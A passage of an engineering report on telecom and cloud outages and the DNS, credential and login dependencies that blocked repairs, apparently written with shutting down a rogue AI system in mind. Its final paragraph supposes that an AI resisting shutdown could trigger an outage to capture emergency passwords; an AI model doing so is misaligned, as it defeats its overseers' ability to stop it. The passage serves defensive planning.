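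Two separate cores should confine such a fault to one of them, as long as Rogers doesn't make the same faulty change to both at once. Rogers is also considering whether each core could back up the other. That would keep more customers connected, but it would need careful design because the cores would share any link between them.

The CRTC has followed up with Rogers every year. In its *Telecom* letter of July 2024, it noted that Rogers had confirmed that all the measures Xona Partners recommended were in place, and required a report within a year on whether they still worked and how the separation of the cores was going. In December 2025, Baggley (2025), writing in *Telecom* for the CRTC's staff, said that work on the core would continue in 2026 and asked for another report. Rogers replied on 10 July 2026, repeating that all the recommended measures are in place and effective, according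 to a summary on the CRTC's *General Information* page. The summary does not describe the separation of the cores as complete.

These assurances come from Rogers. Xona Partners judged the measures satisfactory, but it worked mainly from the company's written answers and meetings with its staff. A more demanding test would be to switch off the core, or a realistic copy of it, and check whether engineers can still log in to the routers.

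Other Canadian carriers may eventually have to meet similar standards. In September 2025, the CRTC opened a consultation on minimum resilience rules and asked which of the experts' recommendations should be mandatory. The regulator's staff followed up in May 2026 with detailed questions, including whether carriers plan to use satellites for out-of-band management and how long their backup power lasts (Omar, 2026, in *Telecom*). The industry would prefer flexible rules. In August, the Canadian Telecommunications Association (2026) pointed to British guidance that focuses on outcomes, arguing that networks differ too much for one set of technical requirements.

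That is a reasonable objection to prescribing equipment. It is a weaker objection to requiring that engineers be able to reach core routers while the core is off, because each carrier could meet that requirement in its own way. The requirement would also cover name lookups and logins, while the recommendation to provide a separate network or link covers only the network path.

### Optus, 8 November 2023

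All mobile, fixed-line and internet services on Optus' network failed at 4:05 a.m., according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. RNZ (2023) reported that the outage affected 10.2 million people and 400,000 businesses.

As at Rogers, a flood of routing information triggered the Optus outage, but this one came from outside the company's network. iTnews' *Optus attributes outage to bad router data from peer* quotes Optus' first explanation, that an international network had sent it changed routes after a routine software upgrade. That network was the internet exchange of Optus' parent company, Singtel, which disputed that this was the cause. iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings* describes the fuller account Optus later gave the Australian Senate. About 90 routers at the edge of the network had automatically isolated themselves to avoid an overload,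 triggered by limits that were default settings.

Rogers' core routers had no limits on the number of routes they accepted and crashed, while Optus' routers had limits and disconnected themselves. The limits may have protected Optus' routers, but both companies lost their national networks and had to send people to the equipment. Rogers adopted limits as part of its remedy, but their effect also depends on what a router does when it reaches one. A router that ignores the excess routes can keep working, while one that disconnects itself from the core may also cut off the engineers who need to repair it.

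Optus took about six hours to find a repair that worked. By 10:21 a.m., according to The Sizzle's *optus ceo fronts senate releases first report on what went wrong*, a newsletter's summary of the Senate submission, engineers had realised that they could restore service by resetting the connections of the routers that had isolated themselves. They had to restart or reconnect some equipment by hand. Optus could not reboot some routers remotely while its network was down, so technicians went to 14 locations across Australia to reconnect them, according to iTnews' *Optus had not contemplated an outage as big as November 8*. Optus also had to coordinate the work with an overseas partner that helped run the network. Service was largely back by 4 p.m., according to Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*, and Optus later reconfigured its gateway routers so that large routing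 changes would not spread in the same way.

Optus has not said publicly whether those 14 sites had console links through another carrier. Any links already in place didn't prevent the site visits, but if there were none, having them might have made the visits unnecessary, since an isolated router can still accept commands through its console port.

### What was missing in each case

| Outage | Path | Power | Names | Logins |
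|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | Out-of-band access failed, cause unpublished | No supply failure reported | Many internal tools needed DNS; effect on out-of-band access unknown | Unknown |
| Rogers, 2022 | Missing: the management network used the failed core | No supply failure reported | No problem reported | Some social media logins needed a device on the Rogers network; router logins unknown |
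| Optus, 2023 | Probably missing at the sites that technicians visited | No supply failure reported | No problem reported | No problem reported |

The cause is well documented only in the Rogers case, where engineers lost the network path to the equipment. The blank entries for name lookup and logins are weak evidence that those systems worked. Engineers who can't connect to a console can't tell whether it would accept their password, so a missing path can hide other dependencies until someone restores it.

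All three companies had prepared for smaller failures. Facebook had run drills for failures as large as the loss of a region. Optus had practised for localised outages, but iTnews quotes an executive who told the Senate that the company had no plan for one of this scale. Rogers trained its staff every year, but its drills had not revealed that the operations centre lacked a backup link. In a regional failure, the rest of the network still carries engineers' commands and phone calls, so a company can pass such a drill even if its management network depends entirely on its core network.

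As far as the published accounts show, the routers, consoles and buildings kept power during all three outages, so technicians who reached a site could start work on equipment that was already on. If a government cut the power to contain an AI system, even a console link with its own network path, domain names and logins would work only until its batteries ran out.

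## How does losing DNS block repairs?

Even with power and a working connection, an engineer needs the address of the machine that needs to be restored. Few people in a large company know these addresses, because staff and software find machines by name. A monitoring dashboard looks up the name of the database that holds its measurements, and an installation tool looks up the name of the store it downloads from. Using names lets operators move a service to new machines by changing a DNS record instead of every program that uses the service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that the company keeps hundreds of thousands of these records for DynamoDB, a database service, and updates them automatically as machines fail or new ones are added.

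When DNS lookups fail, programs can't find working machines, just as outsiders couldn't find Facebook's running DNS servers in 2021. Engineers may lose their dashboards and repair tools just when customers lose the service. Diagnosis also gets harder, because a dashboard may look much the same whether it can't look up a server or the server has crashed.

### How long cached addresses last

Most lookups go through a resolver, a server that finds addresses on behalf of other computers. *The root of the DNS* (2025), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry of internet addresses, traces a lookup of www.potaroo.net. The resolver queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .net. Those refer it to potaroo.net's authoritative servers, which hold the domain's official records and supply the address.

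Resolvers avoid repeating these steps by caching the answers. Each record has a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds a resolver may reuse it before asking again. *From req/res to pub/sub* (2025) found that the TTLs of address records cluster at 20, 60, 300, 600, 1,200 and 3,600 seconds.

Suppose a record has a TTL of 300 seconds and its authoritative servers fail. Each resolver with a cached copy can keep using it until 300 seconds after fetching it. Resolvers fetch a popular name again as soon as their copy expires, so the ages of their copies are spread evenly between zero and 300 seconds. The share of resolvers that can still answer t seconds after the failure is then 1 − t/TTL, for t up to the TTL. After one minute it is 80%, and after five minutes nobody can look up the name. With a TTL of 3,600 seconds, about 92% of resolvers can still answer after five minutes, so an engineer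 who has just broken the servers may see little sign of the failure.

Real caches do worse than this. In *When the Dike Breaks*, Moura, Heidemann and colleagues (2018) had about 9,000 small measuring devices in homes, businesses and universities look up a test domain through their usual resolvers, then discarded every query that reached the domain's authoritative servers. When the resolvers had fetched records cacheable for one hour just before the cut, caches answered only 35% to 70% of queries during that hour, and almost every query failed afterwards. When the resolvers had first fetched the records an hour before the cut, about half of the devices still got answers in the first ten minutes, and about 3% an hour later. Caches fall short partly because a large resolver service may consist of many machines, each with its own cache.

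A partial failure was much milder. When Moura and colleagues discarded half of the queries, nearly all the devices still got answers, because resolvers try again and a single success refills the cache. But the retries add traffic. With 90% of queries lost, the authoritative servers received about eight times their normal traffic.

Resolvers also lose their caches when their software restarts or the machine reboots, so a power cut can erase the records that people could still use during a network cut.

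Some resolvers keep using records after they expire. *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence, Kumari and Sood, 2020), an internet standard, allows this when a resolver can't get a fresh copy. It suggests keeping records for one to three days past expiry, and notes that as much as a week would give people time to notice and fix a problem.

Invalid digital signatures disrupted Germany's .de domains on 5 May 2026. Many domains use DNSSEC, which relies on these signatures to let resolvers detect forged DNS records. During a routine change of keys, DENIC, the registry that runs .de, published mostly invalid signatures. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) traces the fault to in-house software that created three different keys with the same label, so only about a third of the signatures passed the check. Even domains without signatures of their own failed, because resolvers could no longer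 verify the .de records that lead to them.

*When DNSSEC goes wrong*, by Cloudflare engineers Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026), describes how bad signatures for .de affected Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1. Errors climbed for about three hours as cached records expired, but the number of successful answers stayed fairly stable because the resolver kept serving expired records. Cloudflare ended the problem for its own users at 22:17 UTC, nearly three hours after it began, by telling the resolver to skip signature checks for .de. A bug made the resolver report unreachable servers instead of bad signatures, so its error codes would have misled anyone using them to diagnose the fault. The monitoring at DENIC, the .de registry, had caught the bad signatures, but DENIC mishandled the alerts and nobody stepped in promptly.

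### After a wide cut

If every root server became unreachable, DNS would gradually stop working over days. APNIC counted 1,907 root server machines at 1,513 sites in March 2025, so only a deliberate cut or a very large network failure is likely to make them all unreachable. There is little experience of such an outage. In a mailing-list exchange with Niels (2002), Sean Donelan recalled that all the root servers had last been down together on 28 June 1985, and that some DNS software of the time "spun out of control". Niels replied that home computers on dial-up lines routinely started up unable to reach any root server, and that their DNS software coped.

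The root servers' referrals tell a resolver where to find the servers for .com or .de. These referrals have a TTL of two days (Wessels 2015, *Different TTLs in the root zone*), but many resolvers discard them sooner. *Using Long TTLs to Survive DNS Attacks*, a talk by Wessels (2012), lists default caching limits of seven days for the resolver program BIND, but only one day for Unbound and PowerDNS. This fits Vermeer's estimate that most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown of the root.

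The table gives the longest that each kind of data lasts, for resolvers that stay switched on and don't use expired records.

| Time after the cut | What runs out |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Address records with a 300-second TTL, if their authoritative servers are cut off |
| 1 hour | Address records with a 3,600-second TTL, on the same condition |
| 1 day | Referrals from the root, in resolvers with a one-day limit |
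| 2 days | Referrals from the root, in other resolvers |
| 7 days | Permission for isolated copies of the root servers to keep answering |
| 13 days | Signatures on a stored copy of the root's records |

The seven-day limit matters most if a government cuts its country off from the rest of the world. *Doomsday and the DNS resolution* (Bhatia, 2020) works through this case for India, which hosts copies of root servers. Those copies get their data from abroad and can stop answering after seven days without contact. Bhatia suggests that internet providers could then enter the addresses of the servers for .com, .in and other endings by hand. This would help only with servers that people inside the country could still reach.

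A resolver can also keep its own copy of all the root's records, which totaled 2.2 megabytes in March 2025. It then needs no root server until the signatures in the copy expire. In *Root and ARPA DNSSEC operational message*, Wessels (2016) announced that those signatures would be valid for 13 days instead of 10, as a precaution against a worst case.

A stored copy of the root zone is most valuable when a network restarts from fully off. A resolver with an empty cache has only the root server addresses in its configuration, and in an isolated network it may be unable to reach any of those servers. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Domain Name System without Root Servers* (2017) said engineers could instead ask the operators of some 2,000 top-level domains, offline, for their current details, or fetch a copy from a convenient source such as ICANN, the organisation that coordinates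 the root. Engineers can fetch a copy in minutes before a shutdown, but during one they might have to send someone to collect it.

### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

A DNS failure can also come from the automation that maintains the records. AWS splits this work for DynamoDB between two programs. The DNS Planner periodically produces a new plan for which machines should receive traffic, and the DNS Enactor applies it. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate locations, so one can keep working if another fails.

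Late on 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other in AWS's Northern Virginia region:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, began applying it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept issuing newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer plan for DynamoDB's main regional name with its old one.
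4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the one in force.

The deletion removed every address for that name. It also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. AWS had designed the Enactor with as few dependencies as possible so that it would work in any recovery. That design did not protect it from corruption in its own records, and the conflict was possible only because AWS ran more than one Enactor.

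Serving expired records would probably not have helped either. Under the standard by Lawrence and colleagues, a resolver must treat a valid answer from an authoritative server as up to date, even if the answer is that no address exists. The resolver would have replaced the old address, which was still good, with that answer.

The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15 a.m., they had used temporary measures to reconnect some internal services to the database and repair internal tools that had been holding up the rest of the recovery. AWS doesn't identify those tools, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the circular dependency lay. Engineers had restored all the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next 15 minutes as the bad answers cached by resolvers expired.

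Customers had trouble with their own emergency responses during those hours. Many could not sign in to the AWS console until 1:25 a.m., and they could not open support cases until 2:40. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but it then blocked legitimate users because a system holding account details sent it invalid data. Customers who already kept copies of their database tables in other regions could still use those copies.

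Some systems that relied on DynamoDB's DNS name stayed broken after it was restored. EC2, which rents out virtual machines, keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes through a check that uses DynamoDB. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, but for more than two and a half hours the leases lapsed one after another, and EC2 can't start new machines on a server without a lease. When the database returned, the leasing system had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out and it queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming requests and began restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 every server had a lease again. A backlog of network settings then left new machines without proper connections, and EC2 fully recovered at 1:50 p.m.

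The address was missing for 2 hours 37 minutes, and EC2 took another 11 hours 25 minutes to recover. Some clusters of Redshift, a data analysis service, didn't recover until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. Their credentials had expired, so automation tried to replace their underlying machines while EC2 couldn't supply new ones.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the fault and add checks against incorrect plans.

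### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

In December 2024, a new monitoring service overloaded the control planes of OpenAI's clusters, causing an outage that also became a DNS failure. The company had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and found no problem. But every machine in a cluster was making requests that took more work to process in larger clusters. If the work per request grew in proportion to the number of machines, the total load grew with the square of that number, and a cluster ten times larger would have put about a hundred times the load on its control plane.

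The machines that answer users' requests are meant to keep working without the control plane, but at OpenAI they found each other through a DNS service that depended on it. Each machine kept a cache of names, so everything seemed fine for a while. The new service reached the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20 p.m. Alerts fired at 3:13, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, as customers began to notice. The caches emptied over about 20 minutes, and the disruption peaked at 3:40.

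OpenAI blames DNS caching for letting the rollout continue. Staff were monitoring the health of the company's services, which could still use cached addresses, rather than that of the clusters. Without caching, services in the first clusters would have failed early enough for someone to stop the rollout. Once the caches emptied, the load on the DNS servers multiplied, which put still more load on the control plane.

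Engineers couldn't remove the monitoring service until the control plane responded again, so they tried three ways back in at once:

- They made the clusters smaller, so that fewer machines sent requests.
- They blocked network access to the control plane's administrative interface, which stopped new expensive requests and gave the servers time to recover.
- They added capacity to the control plane's servers, so that these could work through the waiting requests and accept the fix.

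Together these measures restored enough control to remove the service, though OpenAI doesn't say which helped most. Engineers also moved traffic to clusters that still worked. The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after they found the cause.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no way to guarantee access to the control plane under such load. It promised break-glass access, a guarded emergency route for when the normal one fails, so that engineers could reach the control plane in any circumstances. Because the servers were too overloaded to respond, this route would need capacity that ordinary requests can't use up, not just a special password.

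The company also promised to make its services less dependent on the control plane for finding each other, to test whether they could run longer without it, and to practise replacing whole clusters quickly. Render, a cloud company, had experienced the same kind of failure. In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Render engineer Mauskop (2024) argues that if OpenAI's clusters resembled Render's, just a couple of lines of configuration could have made the outage much less severe.

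### Clocks and signed names

DNSSEC signatures have start and end dates, so a resolver needs a roughly correct clock to check them. Computers usually get the time from a time server, which they often look up by name in DNS. If a computer's clock is wrong by enough, its resolver rejects the signatures, so the computer can't find the time server and the clock stays wrong.

*DNSSEC validating resolver on machines without RTC or wrong date* (Menšík, 2023) describes this circular dependency in Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora looks for time servers under ntp.org. That domain has no signatures of its own, but the resolver must first check the signatures for .org.

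This problem can arise after a power cut if a machine has no battery to keep its clock running. A network cut alone shouldn't cause it, because clocks keep running. In August 2026, a user of the Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, reported that signed lookups no longer worked after an outage. In *non-working DNSSEC after network outage*, Vidal (2026), who works at the Internet Systems Consortium, which maintains BIND, thought the clock was a possible cause but couldn't be sure without logs. Vidal noted that the problem could arise if the machine served as its own resolver. Mayer (2026), replying in that discussion, had no doubt that the DNS and time services needed each other to start. A speaker at FOSDEM (2024), a conference on open-source software, mentioned very expensive servers that also lose the time when someone switches them off.

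In the same discussion, Andrews (2026) suggested an old remedy, which is to save the time to a file every minute and set the clock from it at startup. This works well after a short outage, but the clock will be behind by however long the machine was off. The root's signatures last 13 days, so if the machine was off for longer, all the current ones will have start dates after the saved time, and the resolver will reject them.

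The machine can also skip the signature check for the time server's name while it starts, as Wouters (2023) proposed in reply to Menšík. An attacker who could forge the DNS answer for that name might then give the machine a false time. Administrators can instead give the machine the numerical addresses of several time servers. One who did so reported on Red Hat Bugzilla, a public bug tracker, that it solved the problem but was "not an ideal solution".

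### Stored addresses and separate resolvers

Stored addresses work for repair equipment in general. An engineer can keep them on paper or in a hosts file, a list on a laptop that matches names to addresses without using DNS. However, stored addresses are harder to keep up to date. As Menšík argued in an exchange with Morris (2023), an operator who uses a name can change its address once, at the server, and every client soon picks up the change. With stored addresses, somebody has to find and correct every copy. Mistakes in a hosts file usually show up quickly because computers normally check it before DNS, but a mistake on paper can go unnoticed until the emergency.

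It therefore makes sense to store only addresses that rarely change. *From req/res to pub/sub* checked records 300 times, waiting one TTL between checks. Among records with TTLs of 300 seconds or less, at least one in ten changed 71 or more times. Among those with TTLs of 600 seconds or more, at least nine in ten did not change at all. Routers, consoles and time servers can have fixed addresses, but a printed list of DynamoDB's machines would soon be out of date.

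A company can also run a separate resolver for its repair tools. This protects against the loss of the main resolver, but not against bad or missing data at the source. During the .de failure, Cloudflare's engineers had to switch off signature checks on both 1.1.1.1 and the separate internal resolver that finds its customers' web servers. An emergency resolver needs its own copy of the records for the repair equipment, and someone has to keep that copy current.

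Longer TTLs require less work, but they also keep wrong records in caches for longer. Resolvers dropped DynamoDB's empty record within 15 minutes, whereas a wrong record with a one-day TTL could remain for a day. *Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values* (Afek and Litmanovich, 2024) proposes a service that would let domain owners correct cached records around the world before they expire, so owners would no longer need short TTLs. The service would need a working network, but the longer TTLs it allowed would keep records in resolvers' caches for longer during a shutdown.

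Registries face the same upkeep on a larger scale. DENIC updates .de incrementally because the domain is so large, and it has no complete file of each version to restore. It is now preparing a faster way to put a valid backup into service.

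## How can responders be locked out of their own accounts?

An engineer with a working connection and the right address still has to log in. Large companies check logins centrally so that they can cancel a departing employee's access everywhere at once and notice a stolen password quickly. As a result, every repair tool depends on the login system, which usually consists of several services that depend on each other.

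### One login, step by step

Suppose an administrator wants to correct a router's configuration from the office. At a company with strict security, the login might go like this:

| Step | What happens | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock the laptop | The laptop checks the password against its own stored record | Nothing else, if the administrator has used this laptop before |
| Single sign-on | The administrator logs in on one page that serves all the company's tools | The network, DNS, the login service and its website certificate |
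| Second factor | The administrator proves possession of a phone or security key | The login service, and sometimes a mobile network |
| Device check | The laptop sends a certificate, a signed file that identifies it | The company's device records, and often a current list of cancelled certificates |
| Short-lived certificate | An issuing server signs a pass that opens other servers for a few hours | The issuing server, single sign-on and accurate clocks |
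| Password vault | The administrator fetches the router's password from an encrypted store | The vault, its database and single sign-on |
| Router login | The router checks the password | A path to the router, and the login service if the router checks passwords centrally |

Only some second factors need a network. A code sent by text message needs the mobile network, and an approval request in an app needs the phone to be online. An app that calculates a six-digit code needs only an accurate clock, and a security key plugs into the laptop. Even with these two, the login service has to be running to check the result.

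With the network off, the administrator can only unlock the laptop. Typing the router's own password into its console would avoid most of the login steps, but this company keeps that password in a vault that requires single sign-on, which doesn't work while the network is off.

### A safe combination in the failed system

Google has an internal password manager where employees share passwords for outside services. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how it failed on 27 September 2012. Google's transport team had emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the staff buses had changed. So many people looked up the new password that the password manager stopped responding, and its backup copy then failed in the same way.

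The on-call engineer in New York tried to restart the password manager without knowing that this required a smart card. Google kept the cards in safes at several offices, but not in New York. A colleague in Australia went to fetch one but couldn't open the safe, because its combination was stored in the password manager they were trying to restart.

A colleague in California had memorised the combination of the safe there, so the team could get a card despite the circular dependency, but the service still wouldn't start with it. The Australian engineers then spent an hour drilling their own safe open, and their cards produced the same error. The team needed another hour to realise that a green light on the card reader didn't mean the card was in correctly. They turned the card over and the service restarted.

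The circular dependency therefore caused only part of the delay. The team already had a usable card when the drilling began, and spent about two more hours on a restart procedure that the engineer on call had never performed. The service had run for five years without an outage. The engineers were also lucky that the barrier was a steel door, which they could drill through, rather than an encrypted file.

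### A login service without enough capacity

On 14 December 2020, Gmail, YouTube, Google Calendar and many other Google services failed for 47 minutes. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* traces the outage to the automated system that sets quotas, or limits on computing capacity, for the Google User ID Service. Google's other services use it to confirm who is making a request.

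Google had been moving the User ID Service to a new quota system. According to *Can Google unplug the internet?*, a blog post from the cloud software company CAST AI, Google registered the service with the new system in October but left parts of the old one in place, which reported the service's usage as zero. A grace period delayed the effect, but when it ended, the automation cut the quota even though the service was in heavy use. In a statement that Bournemouth University reproduced, Google wrote that it "couldn't verify that user requests were authenticated" and so returned errors.

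When a login service can't check identities, refusing everyone is safer than letting anyone into anyone's email. But refusing everyone can also shut out the people who need to repair the service. The outage also affected the consoles that customers use to manage computers they rent from Google. If the tool for raising the quota had checked identities only through the User ID Service, Google's engineers would have faced a circular dependency too. They evidently could make the change, since the outage lasted less than an hour.

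### A login page that needed the failed network

Cloudflare's customers were locked out of their settings on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that a file used by the company's bot-detection software had doubled in size. The file exceeded the software's limit of 200 entries, so the software crashed, which stopped much of the traffic that Cloudflare carries.

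Some customers who wanted to make urgent changes in Cloudflare's dashboard couldn't log in, although the dashboard itself was mostly working. The login page used Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that checks whether a visitor is human, and Turnstile had failed with the network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) notes that this shut out anyone without an active session or a service token, a credential that programs use to log in. The dashboard was hard to reach from 11:30 to 13:10 UTC, and again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overloaded it.

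Other companies use Cloudflare Access to check their employees' logins. Most new logins through it failed until 13:05, but existing sessions continued. Engineers who are already logged in during such an outage should therefore avoid logging out or restarting their laptops. A company could also give its administrators longer sessions, although an attacker who stole a session could then use it for longer.

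Cloudflare's security systems also kept its staff from the tools they needed, both that day and during a shorter outage on 5 December. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare then audited the tools engineers need to see what is happening, find faults and make changes. It built backup authorisation for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies (servers that relay an engineer's connection). After exercises in small teams, more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

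### Recovery keys on crashed servers

A lockout can also happen while the network is working. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that made Windows computers crash each time they started. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed before they could download the correction, so staff had to start them in a recovery mode and delete a file.

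Many of those computers had disks encrypted with BitLocker, a Windows feature. To get at the file, staff often needed a 48-digit recovery key, different for each computer. Companies commonly keep these keys in a central directory, but at some companies the directory's servers had also crashed. If the only copy of a server's recovery key was in the directory on its own encrypted disk, staff couldn't retrieve it.

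To prevent this, a company needs offline copies of only the keys to the servers that hold the directory, because staff can look up the other keys once those servers are running. A second copy of the directory also works if it is somewhere the failure can't reach. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its logins from one such surviving server in 2017.

Power cuts create a similar risk because an encrypted disk locks whenever its computer turns off. In some data centres, servers fetch their disk keys over the network when they start. This is convenient when one server restarts, but if every server is off, the key server has to start first, and its own disk key must come from somewhere else.

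### What expires during a long shutdown

Passwords usually keep working through a shutdown, but many other credentials expire. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it also requires a service to keep issuing replacements, and that service may be off during the shutdown.

The main kinds have these typical lifetimes:

- **Login tickets.** Active Directory, Microsoft's widely used login system, issues tickets that last ten hours by default. A computer can renew them for up to seven days, but each renewal needs a login server. Short-lived certificates for reaching servers often last a working day, or about eight hours.
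- **Device credentials.** A certificate that identifies a laptop commonly lasts a year, and the laptop replaces it well before the end. Microsoft's device management service also treats a laptop as failing its security rules, by default, if it hasn't reported for 30 days.
- **Website certificates.** Browsers use these to confirm that they have reached the real site. Since March 2026, publicly trusted ones may last at most 200 days. Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, mostly issues 90-day certificates and also offers ones that last just over six days.
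- **Revocation data.** This is the list of certificates cancelled before their end date. A company's own Windows certificate server publishes a full list that lasts a week by default.

Suppose every login server and certificate issuer shuts down at once. The table assumes that computers had been renewing their certificates on schedule and that the ages of tickets and revocation lists were spread evenly at the time of the shutdown. Under these assumptions, the expired share grows steadily until it reaches 100%, as it does with cached DNS records.

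| Credential | After 6 hours | After 3 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-hour server certificate | 75% expired | All expired | All expired |
| 10-hour login ticket | 60% expired | All expired | All expired |
| 7-day revocation list | 4% expired | 43% expired | All expired |
| 6-day website certificate, renewed every 3 days | Valid | Valid | All expired |
| 30-day device report | Valid | Valid | Expired |
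| 90-day website certificate, renewed after 60 days | Valid | Valid | Starting to expire |
| One-year device certificate, renewed with 73 days left | Valid | Valid | Valid |

Staff tend to log in at the start of the day, so the figures for tickets are only averages. If everyone logs in at 9 a.m. and the cut comes at 2 p.m., all the tickets are still valid at 6 p.m. and all have expired by 7:30.

An expired ticket does little harm once the login service is back, because staff can get a new one with their passwords. An expired certificate on the login service itself is more serious, because laptops may refuse to connect and replacing the certificate may require an administrator to log in. A public issuer must also confirm that the company controls its domain name before replacing the certificate, usually through DNS or the company's website, so the issuer and the company must be reachable from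 the internet.

Most browsers keep working without an up-to-date revocation list, but Windows normally rejects a smart card login if it can't confirm that the card's certificate is still good. A company that requires smart cards could therefore lose those logins within a week. An administrator can turn the check off, but any card the company had cancelled because it was stolen would then work again.

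Website certificates will become a bigger problem as their lifetimes shrink. The maximum falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. If companies renew 47-day certificates with a third of their life left, the certificates in use when a shutdown begins will have about 16 to 47 days remaining. About 46% of them would expire within 30 days, compared with almost none of today's 90-day certificates.

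A month-long shutdown therefore requires a certificate issuer that works offline. A company can run its own issuer for its repair tools, keep it beside the equipment and set its laptops in advance to trust it. It can also lock away a few emergency certificates with long lifetimes, though a stolen one would remain useful for longer.

### How break-glass access works

*Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, describes break-glass access as bypassing the authorisation system completely. The name comes from fire alarms behind glass. Cloudflare uses the term for procedures that let certain people raise their own privileges. Those procedures help an engineer who is logged in with too few permissions, but one who can't log in at all also needs a separate access path, such as the ones Cloudflare later built.

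The simplest kind of emergency account is one on the equipment itself, with a long random password kept on paper in a safe. Oracle A-Team, a group of engineers at Oracle, recommends that customers of the company's cloud have a dedicated local user with limited privileges. Oracle checks a local user's password instead of the customer's own login service, so the account would still work if that service failed. However, the administrator would still need the internet and Oracle's cloud to use it.

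An emergency control can also share a dependency with the system it is meant to override. Companies install Cloudflare's WARP program on employees' laptops to send their traffic through Cloudflare's security checks, and an emergency override can disconnect the program. Cloudflare (2025) reports that during an outage on 12 June 2025, the override stopped working because it relied on the data store whose failure had caused the outage.

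**Two-person control** stops a dishonest or careless employee from using emergency access alone. Glean, which makes workplace search software, requires one engineer to request the access, with a reason and a time limit, and another authorised employee to approve it. The request goes through Glean's internal administration page, so the process fails if that page is down.

Oracle A-Team also describes a more manual method that requires three people. One looks after the computer that holds an encrypted emergency key, another knows the password to the file containing it, and the last can decrypt the key. If each person has a 70% chance of being reachable, independently of the others, the chance of reaching all three is 0.7³, or about 34%. A company can instead split a key mathematically into five parts, any three of which are enough to rebuild it. The chance of reaching at least three of the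 five holders is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

The extra holders make theft slightly easier. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing any given part, the chance of stealing enough parts rises from one in a million to about ten in a million. With a single holder, it would be one in a hundred. The calculation is too optimistic for an emergency, because a network shutdown can make all the holders unreachable by phone at once. They need to agree on a meeting place in advance, or at least some of them need to work near the equipment.

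**Logging** lets others check afterwards what the engineer did. Barrett and colleagues warn that a record of someone opening an emergency session doesn't show what they did in it, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record typed commands. They prefer tools that each do one job, because these leave a precise record. Google usually leaves reviews to the engineer's own team, whose members can tell whether an action made sense. A team might review the past week's break-glass events at its weekly meeting, and can build a safer tool for any task that keeps requiring emergency access. During a shutdown the central log server may be off too, so the equipment needs to keep its own record until someone can collect it.

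**Regular tests** should cover every step from opening the safe to making a harmless change on the equipment, with the normal login system unavailable. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an outage in which a configuration change made nearly all of Google's public services crash repeatedly. Many internal tools also failed because they ran on the same infrastructure. Some engineers went to secure rooms with dedicated access to Google's systems. The backup tools worked, but Google concluded that its engineers needed to know these tools better and test them more often.

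A test also shows whether the equipment can respond at all, which OpenAI's overloaded control plane could not do in December 2024.

### Can an attacker use it too?

Break-glass access lets responders get around the login system, and the main objection to it is that an intruder could use it too. NHIMG, a group that publishes guidance on digital identities, points out that these accounts are designed to bypass approval steps and extra authentication. If staff start using one for ordinary work, it becomes a permanent administrator account with weaker protection than the others. Beekley (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, describes a related risk when engineers change live systems by hand, because they can make mistakes or lose control of their accounts. Google automates most of these changes and keeps manual routes for cases that automation can't handle.

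Emergency access can be harder to steal than an ordinary login. An intruder on another continent can trick an employee into revealing a password, but can't open a safe or type at a console inside a locked room. This protection disappears if someone saves a copy of the password in an online vault, which may also create a circular dependency.

Misuse of an emergency account should be easy to spot. Administrators log in to their normal accounts many times a day, so one more login attracts little attention. An emergency account should be unused outside drills, so any login can set off an alarm. Alarms help less during a real emergency, when staff expect the account to be in use and the alarm system may be down.

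Companies without official emergency access may resort to riskier workarounds. When normal tools can't recover a system, Barrett and colleagues write, the alternative is to give someone the underlying credentials directly, in a way that prevents any reasonable audit. Engineers under pressure may also share passwords or switch off security checks for everyone. Setting up emergency access beforehand at least lets the company decide who may use it and what they can reach.

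These replies are convincing for accidents and attackers outside the company, but weaker when an intruder is already in the network. The intruder could cause an outage to make staff take out the emergency password and type it into a laptop the intruder controls. An AI system resisting a shutdown might try the same thing. Keeping a clean laptop in the safe with the password, and connecting it directly to the console, would make this much harder.

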